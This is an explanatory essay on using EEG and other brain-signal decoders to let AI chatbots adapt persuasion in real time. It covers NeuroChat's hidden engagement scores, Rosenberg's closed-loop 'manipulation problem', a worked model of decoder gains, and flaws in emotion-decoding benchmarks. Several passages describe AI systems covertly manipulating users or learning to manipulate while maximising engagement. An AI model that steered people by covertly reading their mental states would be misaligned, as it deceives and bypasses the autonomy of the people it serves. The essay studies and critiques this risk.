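# Reading Emotion from Brain Signals in Real Time to Adapt Persuasion

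## What brain recordings can show about attention and emotion

A brain-computer interface measures brain activity and converts it almost immediately into input a computer can use. Engineers first built these systems so that people who could not move or speak could steer a cursor or pick out letters. Some newer systems are made for healthy users and, without waiting for a command, estimate whether the wearer is attentive, overloaded, excited or upset. Someone arguing face to face watches for boredom or irritation and changes approach. An AI system trying to persuade someone might do the same with a feed from the listener's brain, using signals that the listener never chose to send. How well this could work depends first on what the recordings contain.

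*NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a working chatbot tutor that adapts its answers to a person's brain signals. In one example, a person wearing a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four recording electrodes, asks the tutor about the Taiping Rebellion. The tutor runs on OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. While the person reads the answer, software converts the headband's signal into an engagement score, averaged over the last fifteen seconds. When the person starts typing again, the software freezes the score and adds it to the next message to the model, hidden from the person. The model follows a standing instruction on how to interpret the score and adjusts the depth, format and tone of its next answer accordingly. The researchers did not tell participants that any of this was happening.

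### Recording from the scalp, the scanner and inside the skull

The headband uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage differences between points on the scalp. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect there. Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, attribute typical scalp signals to millions of synapses, the junctions between neurons, acting together. Fluid, bone and skin weaken and blur these signals. EEG tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them only to within centimetres, and many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same scalp voltages. This limits what EEG can show about emotion, because some of the structures most involved in it, such as the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, where EEG picks up little.

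Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can measure activity in those regions, but only indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in the blood's magnetic properties, with detail down to millimetres. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) reports that this response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity that causes it. A speaker says eight or more words in that time, so linking a reaction to one of them takes repeated trials or extensive modelling. The person also has to lie still inside a large, expensive machine, which rules out fMRI for everyday use.

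Implanted electrodes avoid most of these problems. Surgeons lay them on the surface of the brain or push them into the tissue, where the finest can track single neurons at sub-millisecond speed. Jain and colleagues put their signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG. But they require surgery, and GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment for the US Congress, noted that the surgical risk confined trials to people with severe disabilities. Implants remain medical devices. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, received permission for its "pivotal" trial in patients with ALS, a paralysing disease, only in November 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, sees implants starting to move into long-term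 home use, though with small groups of patients and patchy follow-up.

So the one method that large numbers of people could wear while using a chatbot is also the one with the poorest signal.

Attention and emotion can also be inferred without EEG, from heart rate, skin conductance (which rises as the sweat glands become active) and pupil size. The brain influences all of these bodily signals, but each has other causes. For example, pupils widen with excitement and mental effort, but also when the room gets darker. Behaviour is another source of evidence, including what a person clicks, writes and says, and how their face and voice change. Much of this reaches a chatbot without any sensor on the head. Baradari and colleagues prefer EEG because it measures neural activity directly, whereas outward behaviour is often ambiguous.

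In practice, brain signals are hard to separate from body signals. Electrodes on the forehead also pick up blinks and activity in the muscles beneath them, so a frown can show up in a recording meant to measure the brain. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, used 64 gel electrodes and, after the session, separated out the components that seemed to come from eyes and muscles. NeuroChat, which had four dry electrodes and had to produce scores in real time, filtered the signal and stopped scoring while the person typed.

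### Turning voltage into a mental state

EEG researchers mostly work with two kinds of measurement. One is the strength, or power, of rhythms at different speeds. Theta waves cycle about 4 to 7 times a second, alpha about 8 to 12 and beta about 13 to 30, although the boundaries vary between studies (NeuroChat defines beta as 11 to 20). The other is the event-related potential, a brief voltage change after a stimulus. A rare or unexpected event produces the P300, a small positive swing about 300 milliseconds later. A word that clashes with what the reader knows produces the N400, a negative swing at around 400 milliseconds. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) cites an experiment in which the word "white" produced an N400 in a sentence about Dutch trains, which are yellow. Researchers usually average such responses over many repetitions, but a system reacting live to a conversation has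 only one response to work with.

Neither kind of measurement comes labelled with a mental state. The usual pairings look like this:

| State | Meaning | Usual sign in EEG | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is | Difference in alpha power between the left and right front of the head | An urge to approach something, which anger can also bring |
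| Arousal | How activated or calm the person is | Less alpha; a larger late positive potential, a slow swing after emotional pictures or words | Alertness or effort without much emotion |
| Attention | What the person is selecting to process | Less alpha; a larger P300 | Surprise |
| Mental workload | The demand that a task places on working memory | More theta at the front, less alpha towards the back | Other differences between an easy task and a hard one |
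| Engagement | Sustained attention and effort, with some motivation behind them | Beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta | Muscle tension; struggling with the material |

Psychologists often map feelings on two axes, valence and arousal, as James Russell proposed in 1980. Fear and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. For affective decoding, the inference of emotion from signals, researchers typically show people film clips or pictures, ask them to rate their feelings on both scales, and look for features of the recording that correlate with the ratings.

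A persuader would need to know both how strong an emotion is and whether it is positive or negative. A jump in arousal after a sentence about immigration might be enthusiasm or fury, and each calls for a different next sentence. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports a similar problem. Thirteen students, selected for broadly egalitarian views, read comments about topics such as racism and women's rights, one word at a time. From 600 milliseconds of EEG, the software could distinguish morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy on average, but it could not detect whether the reader agreed with the comment.

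Engagement shows how much can hang on a definition. NeuroChat's raw score is

E = beta / (alpha + theta)

and because people's brains differ, the software rescales it for each wearer:

E_norm = (E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

The minimum and maximum come from two minutes of relaxing and two minutes of a word-association game. Someone with a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.9 who scored 0.65 while reading would get 0.5, halfway up their own range. Even after this rescaling, differences between people accounted for more than a third of the variation in the scores.

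The engagement formula puts theta in the denominator, as a sign of fatigue or slipping vigilance, so more theta means a lower score. Workload researchers, however, treat more theta at the front of the head as a sign of harder thinking. Evidence supports both interpretations, and the rhythm's location on the head helps to distinguish them. But the Muse 2's electrodes are on the forehead and behind the ears, with none at either of the two midline positions that a common workload ratio requires.

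Baradari and colleagues met the same ambiguity in their instructions to the language model. When they asked it to optimise for engagement, its answers were too casual and upbeat. They kept the same formula for the score but described it to the model as a stand-in for cognitive load, and the teaching improved.

### How a decoder learns

Researchers can interpret brain recordings with a simple fixed formula or with a decoder, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples which patterns go with which state. The workload decoder that Mihić Zidar and colleagues built for spoken conversation is a fairly typical example.

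To train the decoder, the researchers recorded EEG at two known levels of workload. A volunteer spent twenty ten-second rounds repeatedly subtracting numbers (high workload) and another twenty relaxing and thinking of a pleasant memory (low workload). Software cut the recording into one-second pieces and measured theta and alpha power in weighted combinations of electrodes. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, then found the weighted sum of those measurements that best separated the two conditions. The decoder uses this sum to turn each new second of EEG into a single number. It classifies numbers above zero as high workload and numbers below zero as low, and a greater distance from zero indicates a clearer classification.

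One can convert that number into a probability. A reading of 80% means that that one-second stretch of EEG resembles the subtraction examples much more than the resting ones. It doesn't show what the person was thinking or why the work felt hard. On examples held back from training, the decoder was right 68% of the time for one volunteer and 81% for the other. Guessing would rarely have scored above 54%.

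The researchers then tested the method during a spelling contest with a voice chatbot, in which the words got harder, going from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". Estimated workload rose steadily for the first volunteer. For the second it rose and then fell, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. With only two volunteers, the test shows little more than that the method can run during a conversation.

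The training labels also mix effort with valence. Participants recalled a pleasant memory in the easy condition and did mental arithmetic in the hard one, and a decoder will use any difference that separates the two. However, earlier decoders trained on arithmetic have also worked on other tasks, including reading, which suggests that they detect something general about mental load.

A second decoder in the same study, for whether a person silently agrees with what a system has just done, transferred less well to speech. It had been trained on the brain's response to a cursor jumping towards or away from a target. Each jump has an exact starting time, but few moments in speech do. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout, and the researchers did not pursue the analysis.

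Designers can make a system account for this uncertainty. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) proposes a speech and language support system that uses neural readings only as estimates with a stated margin of error, and relies on the user's behaviour instead when confidence is low. A cautious persuader would presumably want the same rule, since a wrong guess about the listener's mood could be worse than no guess.

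### Passive, neuroadaptive, read-only and write-in

*Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* summarises Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe's scheme for sorting brain-computer interfaces by what the user has to do. With an active interface, the user deliberately produces a signal, for instance by imagining a hand movement. A reactive interface detects which of several external stimuli, such as flashing letters, the user is attending to. A passive interface reads spontaneous brain activity without any command from the user, and it works whether or not the user is aware of what information the machine receives.

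A neuroadaptive system automatically changes its behaviour according to such a reading. NeuroChat is one example, and it also forms a closed loop because it acts, measures the response and uses the measurement to choose its next action.

A read-only interface records brain activity without changing it, while a write-in interface changes it directly, for example with electrical pulses. These terms are common in the field. The moderator of a National Academies workshop spoke of technologies that "read" the brain and "write" to it, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an MIT essay on clinical uses, divides interfaces into read-out and write-in. Some devices do both, such as adaptive deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, which record a patient's brain rhythms and adjust their pulses in response. GAO's definition of a brain-computer interface excludes stimulating devices, while the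 definition Jain and colleagues use allows them, so general statements about what "brain-computer interfaces" do to people need care.

### Three lines of research

Rosalind Picard of MIT gave affective computing its name, and her 1997 book *Affective Computing* argued that computers should be able to recognise and respond to human emotion. Researchers in the field have worked with faces, voices, heart rate and skin conductance at least as much as with the brain. Much of the practice of labelling recordings by valence and arousal comes from their work.

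Neuromarketing developed in the early 2000s to study why people buy things. In a 2004 fMRI experiment, Samuel McClure and colleagues gave people Coke and Pepsi and found that knowing the brand could alter both their preference and their brain activity. Neuromarketing is the closest of the three traditions to persuasion in its aims, but it has generally worked more slowly, testing an advertisement on a small group and then revising it for everyone. The Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024) predicts that brain-computer interfaces will give marketers "real-time insights into emotional and cognitive responses", which would let them see how individual consumers respond.

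Neuroadaptive research began with machines that people had to supervise. In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues introduced the engagement index and used it to switch a tracking task between a person and a computer. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* credits them with the first such brain-based system. Zander defined the passive brain-computer interface in 2008, according to his university, BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg, and in 2016 he and his colleagues used one to steer a cursor without the user's deliberate control. The field is now well funded and has turned towards AI. The programme of its April 2026 conference, NAT26 (2026), features a €30 million project on "neuroadaptive artificial intelligence". In *NAT'26*, a notice for the same event, Zander Labs advertised a chatbot with live cognitive monitoring and promoted the technology for the "hyperpersonalization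 of AI systems".

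## The argument that reading the brain is enough to influence it

A chatbot that monitors its user's mental state could use the readings to explain things better. It could also use them to sell insurance or win votes, and for that it would not need to stimulate the brain. It would only need to choose its words to suit the reading. The argument that this would work rests on four claims:

1. The brain signal reveals the person's state, such as boredom, irritation or excitement.
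2. That state predicts which message will work.
3. The system can produce that message before the state passes.
4. The system observes the result and uses it to choose the next message.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Even a perfect detector of irritation would not help a persuader if irritated people responded to the same arguments as everyone else.

### What would test each claim

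To find out whether the signal reveals a mental state, researchers train a decoder on some people's recordings and test it on other people, or on the same people another day. The decoder has to do better than chance and better than data that is easier to collect. If someone's typing already reveals their irritation, a forehead sensor that detects it adds little. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, are deeply worried about manipulation through brain interfaces, yet they describe the output of consumer headsets as only rough estimates of states like stress or focus.

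Even a correct reading may be too coarse to act on. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives live readings of mental load, engagement or emotion and adapts its material to them. The decoder reduces a mixed feeling to a label such as "negative valence", and the model has to infer the rest from context. In the paper's example, a pattern associated with frustration might mean that the person wants help, wants to do something else or is physically uncomfortable, and the model can't reliably tell these apart without asking.

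To test whether a person's emotional state predicts which message will work best on them, an experiment would need to measure people's states first and then assign messages at random. It might show that anxious people respond more to a warning and calm people more to a list of benefits. A weaker result, easily mistaken for this one, would be that excited people give more to charity whichever appeal they hear. Excitement would then predict donations well, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between appeals. It could still help with timing, because a system could wait to ask until the person was excited.

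Speed is mostly an engineering problem. Copywriters once had to write every version of a message in advance, but a language model can write a new one in seconds, as the NeuroChat tutor already does. Reading the brain may be the slower step, since a flash of annoyance can end before it shows up in NeuroChat's fifteen-second average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine systems that intervene within milliseconds. That speed would matter for a robotic arm or a stimulator, but a person needs a few seconds to read a sentence.

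Testing the claim about feedback calls for a randomised trial of the whole system. One group would talk to a chatbot that used their live readings, and another would talk to the same chatbot using somebody else's readings. The researchers would then compare what each group believed or bought. Without the second group, they could mistake the chatbot's ordinary persuasiveness for an effect of the headband.

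*Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system that learns to maximise approval, clicks or watch time could raise its score by manipulating people, even if its designers never wanted that. A system could learn to maximise a live engagement score in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility for brain interfaces, and add that people might not notice the influence or might invent reasons afterwards for what they did.

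### Persuasion as a control problem

Engineers use control theory to design systems that act, measure the effect and adjust. Louis Rosenberg, a virtual reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, applied it to persuasive chatbots in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). He compares such a chatbot to a household thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat adjusts the heating according to the difference. In the persuasive version, the sponsor's objective replaces the desired temperature, the listener replaces the house, and the conversation replaces the heating.

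Each turn of such a conversation has four stages. The system senses a signal, infers the listener's likely state, chooses a message and observes what happens. One way to make the choice is to work out, for each possible message m:

P(m works) = sum over all states of P(state | signal) × P(m works | state)

Suppose a reading makes it 70% likely that the listener is irritated and 30% likely that they are bored. A joke persuades 5% of irritated listeners and 15% of bored ones, while a plain answer persuades 10% and 6%. Overall, the joke has an 8% chance of working and the plain answer 8.8%, so the system gives the plain answer. If the reading had put irritation at 60% and boredom at 40%, the system would have chosen the joke, with a 9% chance against 8.4%. The decoder supplies the probabilities that the listener is irritated or bored. The success rates for each reply have to come from experience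 with how people in each state respond, which a better sensor cannot supply.

A fixed message, such as a billboard, involves no sensing. Microtargeting tailors a message once, using known facts such as age or politics. If the tailoring is based on a wrong guess, the message stays wrong until someone runs a new campaign. A closed-loop system can abandon a failing argument and try another, so it can start out knowing very little about the listener. Rosenberg compares existing social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles".

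The thermostat comparison makes persuasion look easier than it is. A thermostat controls the temperature it measures. A headband measures something like arousal, but the sponsor wants a sale or a vote, which may happen days later, where the system can't detect it. A system that adjusted its message to increase excitement might therefore excite a listener without producing a sale. Heating also reliably warms a room, whereas a joke about immigration might push a listener in either direction.

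One objection to Rosenberg's argument is that salespeople have always read their customers and adjusted their pitch. He accepts the comparison but expects machines to be better at it. He cites research on detecting facial expressions too brief or subtle for a person to see, and on reading emotion from faint changes in facial colour. A system could also record whether facts, emotional appeals or insecurities work best on each person. He points to DeepNash, a program that learned to bluff human opponents at the board game Stratego, as evidence that AI can be strategic. All of this concerns perception and planning, and none of it measures whether a system that can see tiny changes in a face persuades more people than one that can't.

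Rosenberg's loop uses words, voice, face and eyes, and he does not mention brain signals, so the loop can run without a brain interface. A headband would add another sensor to a system that already had several. Rosenberg (2026) has since turned to AI in smart glasses, pendants and earbuds, which he calls a prosthetic instead of a tool. He argues that a bicycle amplifies what its rider does, but a talking assistant also influences its wearer, possibly on a sponsor's behalf. He would forbid AI agents from using closed loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when they have asked, he would allow such loops only in medicine, health and education, case by case, for people who opt in.

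The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, applied similar reasoning to brain data in September 2026. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers systems that combine AI with neurotechnology to monitor, interpret or interact with brain activity. The group holds that these systems differ fundamentally from conventional digital ones because they could infer hidden mental states, adapt to the person, personalise influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback.

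Most of that list also describes a video feed, which adapts, personalises, learns from the viewer's response, and estimates the viewer's state from what they watch and skip. Any fundamental difference must therefore lie in how much more the brain signal reveals. The group cautions that many of the capabilities are unevenly developed, and that some of its concerns are about what may build up as the technologies advance.

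The group's more distinctive point is about what it calls infrastructure, meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that collect brain data and put it to new uses. On this view, the device that reads the brain need not be the one that influences the person. A company could collect reactions through a meditation app, train a model on them and use that model in a different product. This is also why the group wants the law to protect inferences from brain data as well as the data itself, as ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports.

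### How much a decoder could add

A made-up example shows how a decoder's accuracy would affect persuasion. A campaign can frame the same request in a hopeful or an alarming way, and each framing suits half the audience. Either framing persuades 12 in 100 of the people it suits and 8 in 100 of the others. A campaign that guesses which framing to show each person will be right half the time and persuade 10 in 100 overall.

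Now give the campaign a decoder that identifies the suited framing 60% of the time. Of every 100 people, 60 get the suited framing and 40 get the other, so the campaign persuades 60 × 0.12 + 40 × 0.08 = 10.4. In general, for a decoder with accuracy p:

people persuaded per 100 = 8 + 4p

| How the campaign picks the framing | How often it is right | Persuaded per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10.0 |
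| One reading from a 60% decoder | 60% | 10.4 |
| Majority vote over 25 independent readings at 60% | about 85% | 11.4 |
| One reading from a 90% decoder | 90% | 11.6 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 12.0 |

An extra 0.4 people in 100 is nearly trivial for any one listener, but it comes to 4,000 people across a million listeners. Even perfect knowledge adds only 2 in 100, because the gap between the framings limits the gain.

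The majority vote is what makes weak decoders worth worrying about. If each of the 25 readings has an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least 13 are right is

sum from k = 13 to 25 of C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.846

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k readings out of 25. A device that someone wears all day could collect 25 readings easily. Even at NeuroChat's pace of one every fifteen seconds, it would take just over six minutes.

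Independence is a big assumption, though. Readings taken a few seconds apart come from the same person and the same electrodes, and often from the same facial expression. In the extreme case, if all 25 readings are right or wrong together, the vote is no more accurate than a single reading.

Averaging more readings can even make the results slightly worse. Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time for half the audience but only 40% for the other half, perhaps because their brain rhythms differ from those in the training data, so that its average accuracy is still 60%. With 25 readings each, people in the first half almost always get the framing that suits them, while those in the second half get it only about 15% of the time. Overall, the campaign is right for 58% of people and persuades 10.3 in 100, because averaging makes the decoder more consistently wrong about the people it misreads.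 If the system also recorded what those people went on to do, it might learn to give less weight to its readings of them, so the feedback step is worth more than extra readings here.

The decoder also adds nothing if both framings work equally well. If each persuades 10 in 100 people whatever their emotional state, the campaign persuades 10 whether it chooses the framing with a perfect decoder or a coin flip. The gain over guessing is the difference in how well the framings work multiplied by the decoder's edge over chance, so it is zero if either is zero.

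Guessing may be too low a baseline anyway. Suppose a chatbot can already pick the right framing for someone 80% of the time from the conversation alone. It then persuades 11.2 in 100 people without a headband. A single brain reading that is right 60% of the time should never change the chatbot's choice, because the conversation is more reliable whenever the two conflict. It would take four independent readings that all contradict the conversation to outweigh it.

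### Reading compared with writing

A device that only records brain signals can't influence anyone by itself, because something has to act on the recording. The important comparison is between acting on the brain through words, pictures and sounds that the person perceives and acting on it through pulses that bypass the senses.

| | Reading the brain and adapting content | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
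| Precision | Rough estimate of the person's state, but the message can be as specific as language allows | Implanted electrodes can target a small area, but cannot convey a particular opinion |
| Reach | Anyone who wears a sensor while using a connected app | Mostly patients under medical supervision |
| Cost | A consumer gadget, plus software that is cheap to copy | High for implants, which need an operation and follow-up |
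| Surgery | None for EEG | Needed for implants; weaker stimulators work through the scalp |
| Detectability | Low: the result looks like ordinary content | Device records could show the pulses, though the wearer might not feel them |
| Consent | People may agree to wellness tracking without expecting persuasion | Medical consent to treatment, which may not foresee everything an adaptive device does |
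| Chance to reject the message | The person can disagree, check the facts or leave | There is no message to assess, only a changed state |

Precision is the hardest row to judge. A surgeon can place an electrode within millimetres of its target, and a pulse may calm a tremor or shift a mood. But a persuader's target is usually a belief. A persuader can name a particular bank in a sentence, while nobody knows how to use a pulse to make a patient prefer that bank.

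The argument that reading is the larger risk is that ordinary content does the influencing, so the system needs no new way of acting on the brain and can reach everyone who wears the sensor. A listener who hears a reassuring sentence also cannot tell that the system chose it because their arousal had just risen, or what it would have said otherwise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasize that people can see when they have typed a wrong letter but get no such sign when a system misreads or exploits their brain signals. They argue that ordinary consent therefore breaks down, and that the AI should owe its user the kind of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client.

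Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who co-wrote that paper, had described a consumer version of the problem in a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council. She imagined someone watching TikTok while wearing earbuds that sense brain activity. The app could detect the viewer's reaction to each video and serve more of the same, or it could be "trying to amp you up and make you frustrated and angry". She gave this as an example of a device that both reads from the brain and writes to it. By the usual definition, though, the earbuds only read, because the influence comes from the videos.

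Farahany thought that TikTok's algorithm might currently reveal more about a viewer's mind than the earbuds could. She was concerned about combining the two, because the brain signal might supply feelings that the viewer never expressed by swiping or clicking. As in the example of the chatbot that is already right 80% of the time, these feelings help a persuader only if they change which message is best and the sensor detects them reliably enough to outweigh all the app's other data.

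Farahany made a stronger case about timing. A sensor might show when someone was tired and more likely to buy something they shouldn't. A persuader with such a sensor could use a single framing and wait for that moment. Her most striking example was a marketing experiment for the beer company Coors. Researchers played sounds and showed images to people who had just woken and were about to fall asleep again, and who later reported dreaming of mountains and water, and of the beer as refreshing. Farahany pointed out that a watch or sleep mask could detect the moment of waking, and a bedside speaker could then play the soundtrack without the sleeper's consent. She cited no effect on sales, and people who dream about a beer may not buy it.

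She was less troubled by ordinary neuromarketing, which tests advertisements on volunteers. In a live loop, the company measures the brain of the same person it is trying to persuade.

Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, thinks brain data makes an existing problem worse. He said in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a November 2025 feature reprinted from *Nature*, that adding it "is like giving steroids to the existing data economy". This fits his earlier conclusion in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) that manipulation through AI is not different in kind from manipulation between people, but may get past people's defences more easily because it is pervasive, automatic and opaque.

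Ienca sets four conditions for manipulation: someone intends it, the outcome favours one side, the method is hidden, and it violates the target's autonomy. A company that secretly used headband readings to sell people things they didn't want would meet all four. If a system came to behave the same way while maximising engagement, the target would be no better off, but it might not count as manipulation under Ienca's definition because nobody designed it to bypass reason.

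The argument that writing to the brain is riskier than reading it rests on the last row of the table. However well a system times its message, the listener still hears a claim and can doubt it, look it up or ask a friend. Stimulation bypasses perception and judgement. A patient whose mood lifts after a change in the pulses may notice only that a plan now seems more attractive. The essay from MIT lists mood changes and cognitive effects among the side effects of badly tuned deep brain stimulation, and warns that a device that misreads the patient's state could make their mood worse. It also discusses "brainjacking", in which an attacker hacks an implant and changes its settings.

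Adaptive stimulators raise a further problem because the patient does not approve each change. In *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) suggest that a device that adjusts its own intervention in the brain might infringe the user's mental rights if it goes beyond what the user first consented to. Someone wearing a read-only headband could complain of lost privacy or deceit, but no machine would have altered their brain directly.

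Few authors directly compare reading the brain and writing to it as means of influence. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, by Ienca and Andorno, treats both accessing and manipulating information from the brain as new possibilities that need a human-rights response. The European Group on Ethics likewise treats collection, interpretation and modulation as parts of one infrastructure. Farahany's TikTok example makes it hard to separate reading from writing, and Rosenberg's argument is about conversation.

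Together, their arguments suggest that writing to the brain could affect each person more, while reading it could reach far more people. In the made-up campaign, a 60% decoder persuaded 4,000 extra people out of a million. A stimulator that changed the mind of every one of 1,000 patients would change fewer minds in total, though its effect on each of them would be much more serious. The need for surgery limits how many people can have stimulators. According to Scientific American, about 90 people had received implants to control assistive devices over two decades, while many thousands of enthusiasts were already using headsets. How many people a decoder could help persuade depends on whether it really reaches 60% and whether the framings really differ.

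Some products already don't fit neatly into either column. The FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, both sold as sleep aids, monitor EEG and play sounds in response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this neuromodulation and count the devices as two-way interfaces, although the sound reaches the brain through the senses, as an advertisement does. An implant could also influence its user without stimulation or persuasion. One Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak uses the chatbot Grok to draft replies, which lets him keep up with normal conversation. Farahany suspects that a chatbot used this way would shape what its user says, and eventually how he thinks, because people absorb what they express.

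Tom Oxley, who runs the implant company Synchron, expects interfaces to combine brain data with people's other digital data, infer more about their inner lives and respond in ways that might nudge their thinking. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds large AI models of brain activity, is sceptical. "It's not magic," she told *Nature*. A decoder can detect only what its training data allow, and those data are hard to get.

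## How accurately emotion can be decoded from brain signals

Published accuracies are often far higher than the 60% assumed for the campaign in the last section. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) cites two recent decoders with reported accuracies of 97.70% and 92.35% at telling positive, neutral and negative emotions apart. But many of the figures above 90% come from tests that a decoder can pass without detecting emotion. When researchers fix those flaws, accuracy falls sharply, sometimes to the level of guessing.

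### The standard test

A volunteer wears an EEG cap and watches short videos that are meant to provoke different emotions. Each video counts as one trial. Researchers train a decoder on some of the recordings and count how often it identifies the emotion correctly in the rest. Many studies skip the recording stage and reuse public datasets, such as these four:

| Dataset | Viewers | What they watched | Electrodes | Source of the emotion label |
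|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 32 | 40 one-minute music videos | 32 | Viewer's own ratings, from 1 to 9 |
| DREAMER | 23 | 18 film clips | 14, on a low-cost wireless headset | Viewer's own ratings, from 1 to 5 |
| SEED | 15 | 15 film clips of about four minutes | 62 | The clip: positive, neutral or negative |
| FACED | 123 | 28 video clips | 32 | The clip: one of nine emotional states |

In SEED and FACED, the label is the emotion that the researchers expected a clip to produce. The SEED team asked viewers what they felt after each clip but didn't use the answers in the labels, according to *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025), a review of the field. A viewer who was bored by a comedy is therefore still labeled as feeling positive.

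Researchers usually reduce viewers' own ratings on DEAP's nine-point scale to "high" and "low", and the review found seven different cut-offs in use. If ratings of 5 or below count as low, a program that predicts "high" every time, without using brain data, gets valence right 56.5% of the time. With the cut-off at 4, the same program is right 72.2% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be a modest success or a failure, depending on the cut-off.

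DEAP's creators reported modest accuracies of 57.6% for valence and 62.0% for arousal. *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER* (Pandilova, Stojmenski and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later papers on the same recordings reported 85%, 91% and even 99%.

### How test data leaks into training

Some of that rise comes from better models, but a lot of it is due to data leakage, where information from the test recordings reaches the model while researchers are training or choosing it.

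In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used DEAP, most of them among the most cited of their year. They looked for four mistakes that let test data influence the model, and found at least one in 88 papers (about 87%). Forty-two papers had one mistake, 33 had two, 11 had three and two had all four.

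The commonest mistake, in 58 papers, came from cutting up trials. Each DEAP viewer supplies only 40 trials, which is very few for training a model, so researchers often chop each one-minute recording into shorter pieces. This is harmless if all the pieces of a trial stay together, either in the training data or in the test data. Khan and colleagues demonstrated what happens if they don't:

1. They cut one viewer's 40 trials into one-second pieces, which makes 2,400. Each piece inherits the valence label of its trial.
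2. They divided the pieces into five groups without keeping trials together, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, taking each group in turn. For a typical test piece, about 47 of the 59 other pieces from the same minute were in the training data, all with the same label.
3. For each test piece, the classifier found the five most similar training pieces and went with the majority of their labels.
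4. EEG from the same minute tends to look alike whatever the person feels, because the electrodes have not moved and drowsiness and muscle tension change slowly. The most similar pieces therefore tended to come from the same trial, and the classifier could copy the answer from them.

The classifier got valence right about 53% of the time on uncut trials. Cutting each trial into six pieces raised accuracy above 90%, and cutting it into 60 raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The researchers then ran the test correctly by holding out all the pieces of a trial together, and accuracy stayed near 52% however finely they cut the trials. In the earlier tests, the classifier had learned to recognise which minute a piece came from and almost nothing about valence.

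As a control, the researchers put a 64-electrode cap on a watermelon. They recorded for more than an hour, took 40 one-minute "trials" from the recording and gave each one a random label. Although there was no emotion to detect, accuracy still rose in much the same way when they cut the trials into more pieces.

Two of the other mistakes also inflated accuracy on the watermelon. When Khan and colleagues adjusted their models' settings using the test data as well as the training data, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 84.4% on DEAP valence and from 50.5% to 77.6% on the watermelon. Choosing the most informative features from the whole dataset, instead of from the training data alone, added about 15 percentage points on DEAP and 17 on the watermelon. Only two of the 37 papers that narrowed down their features clearly did so correctly.

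These experiments show how large the inflation can get, but it may have been smaller in any particular paper. Khan and colleagues also had to judge most papers by their written methods, which were often vague, because only eight linked to their code. But the problem is explicit in some papers. For example, *Modeling multiscale neural dynamics for EEG-based emotion recognition* reports 99.61% on DEAP, and its methods explain that pieces of the same trial could land in both training and test data.

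A subtler leak comes from deciding when to stop training. Researchers often save a copy of the model after each round and report the copy that scores best. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, compared choosing among five copies with choosing among 80. In one experiment on SEED, choosing among 80 raised accuracy by 6.24 points on the trials used for choosing, but not on other trials from the same session. When the training and test recordings came from different sessions, slightly more than half of the gain carried over. In both cases, choosing the best copy required the correct answers for some of the test session, which a live system would not have.

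### Recognising the person

Someone selling a decoder would want it to work on new customers, so the more relevant test uses people, as well as trials, that the model wasn't trained on. Pandilova and colleagues made the test on DEAP stricter one step at a time, keeping the features and type of model the same. Their score is the chance that the model ranks a random "high" example above a random "low" one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

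| How the test divides the recordings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping four-second pieces, shuffled | 0.689 | 0.711 |
| Whole trials kept together, same people in training and test | 0.625 | 0.653 |
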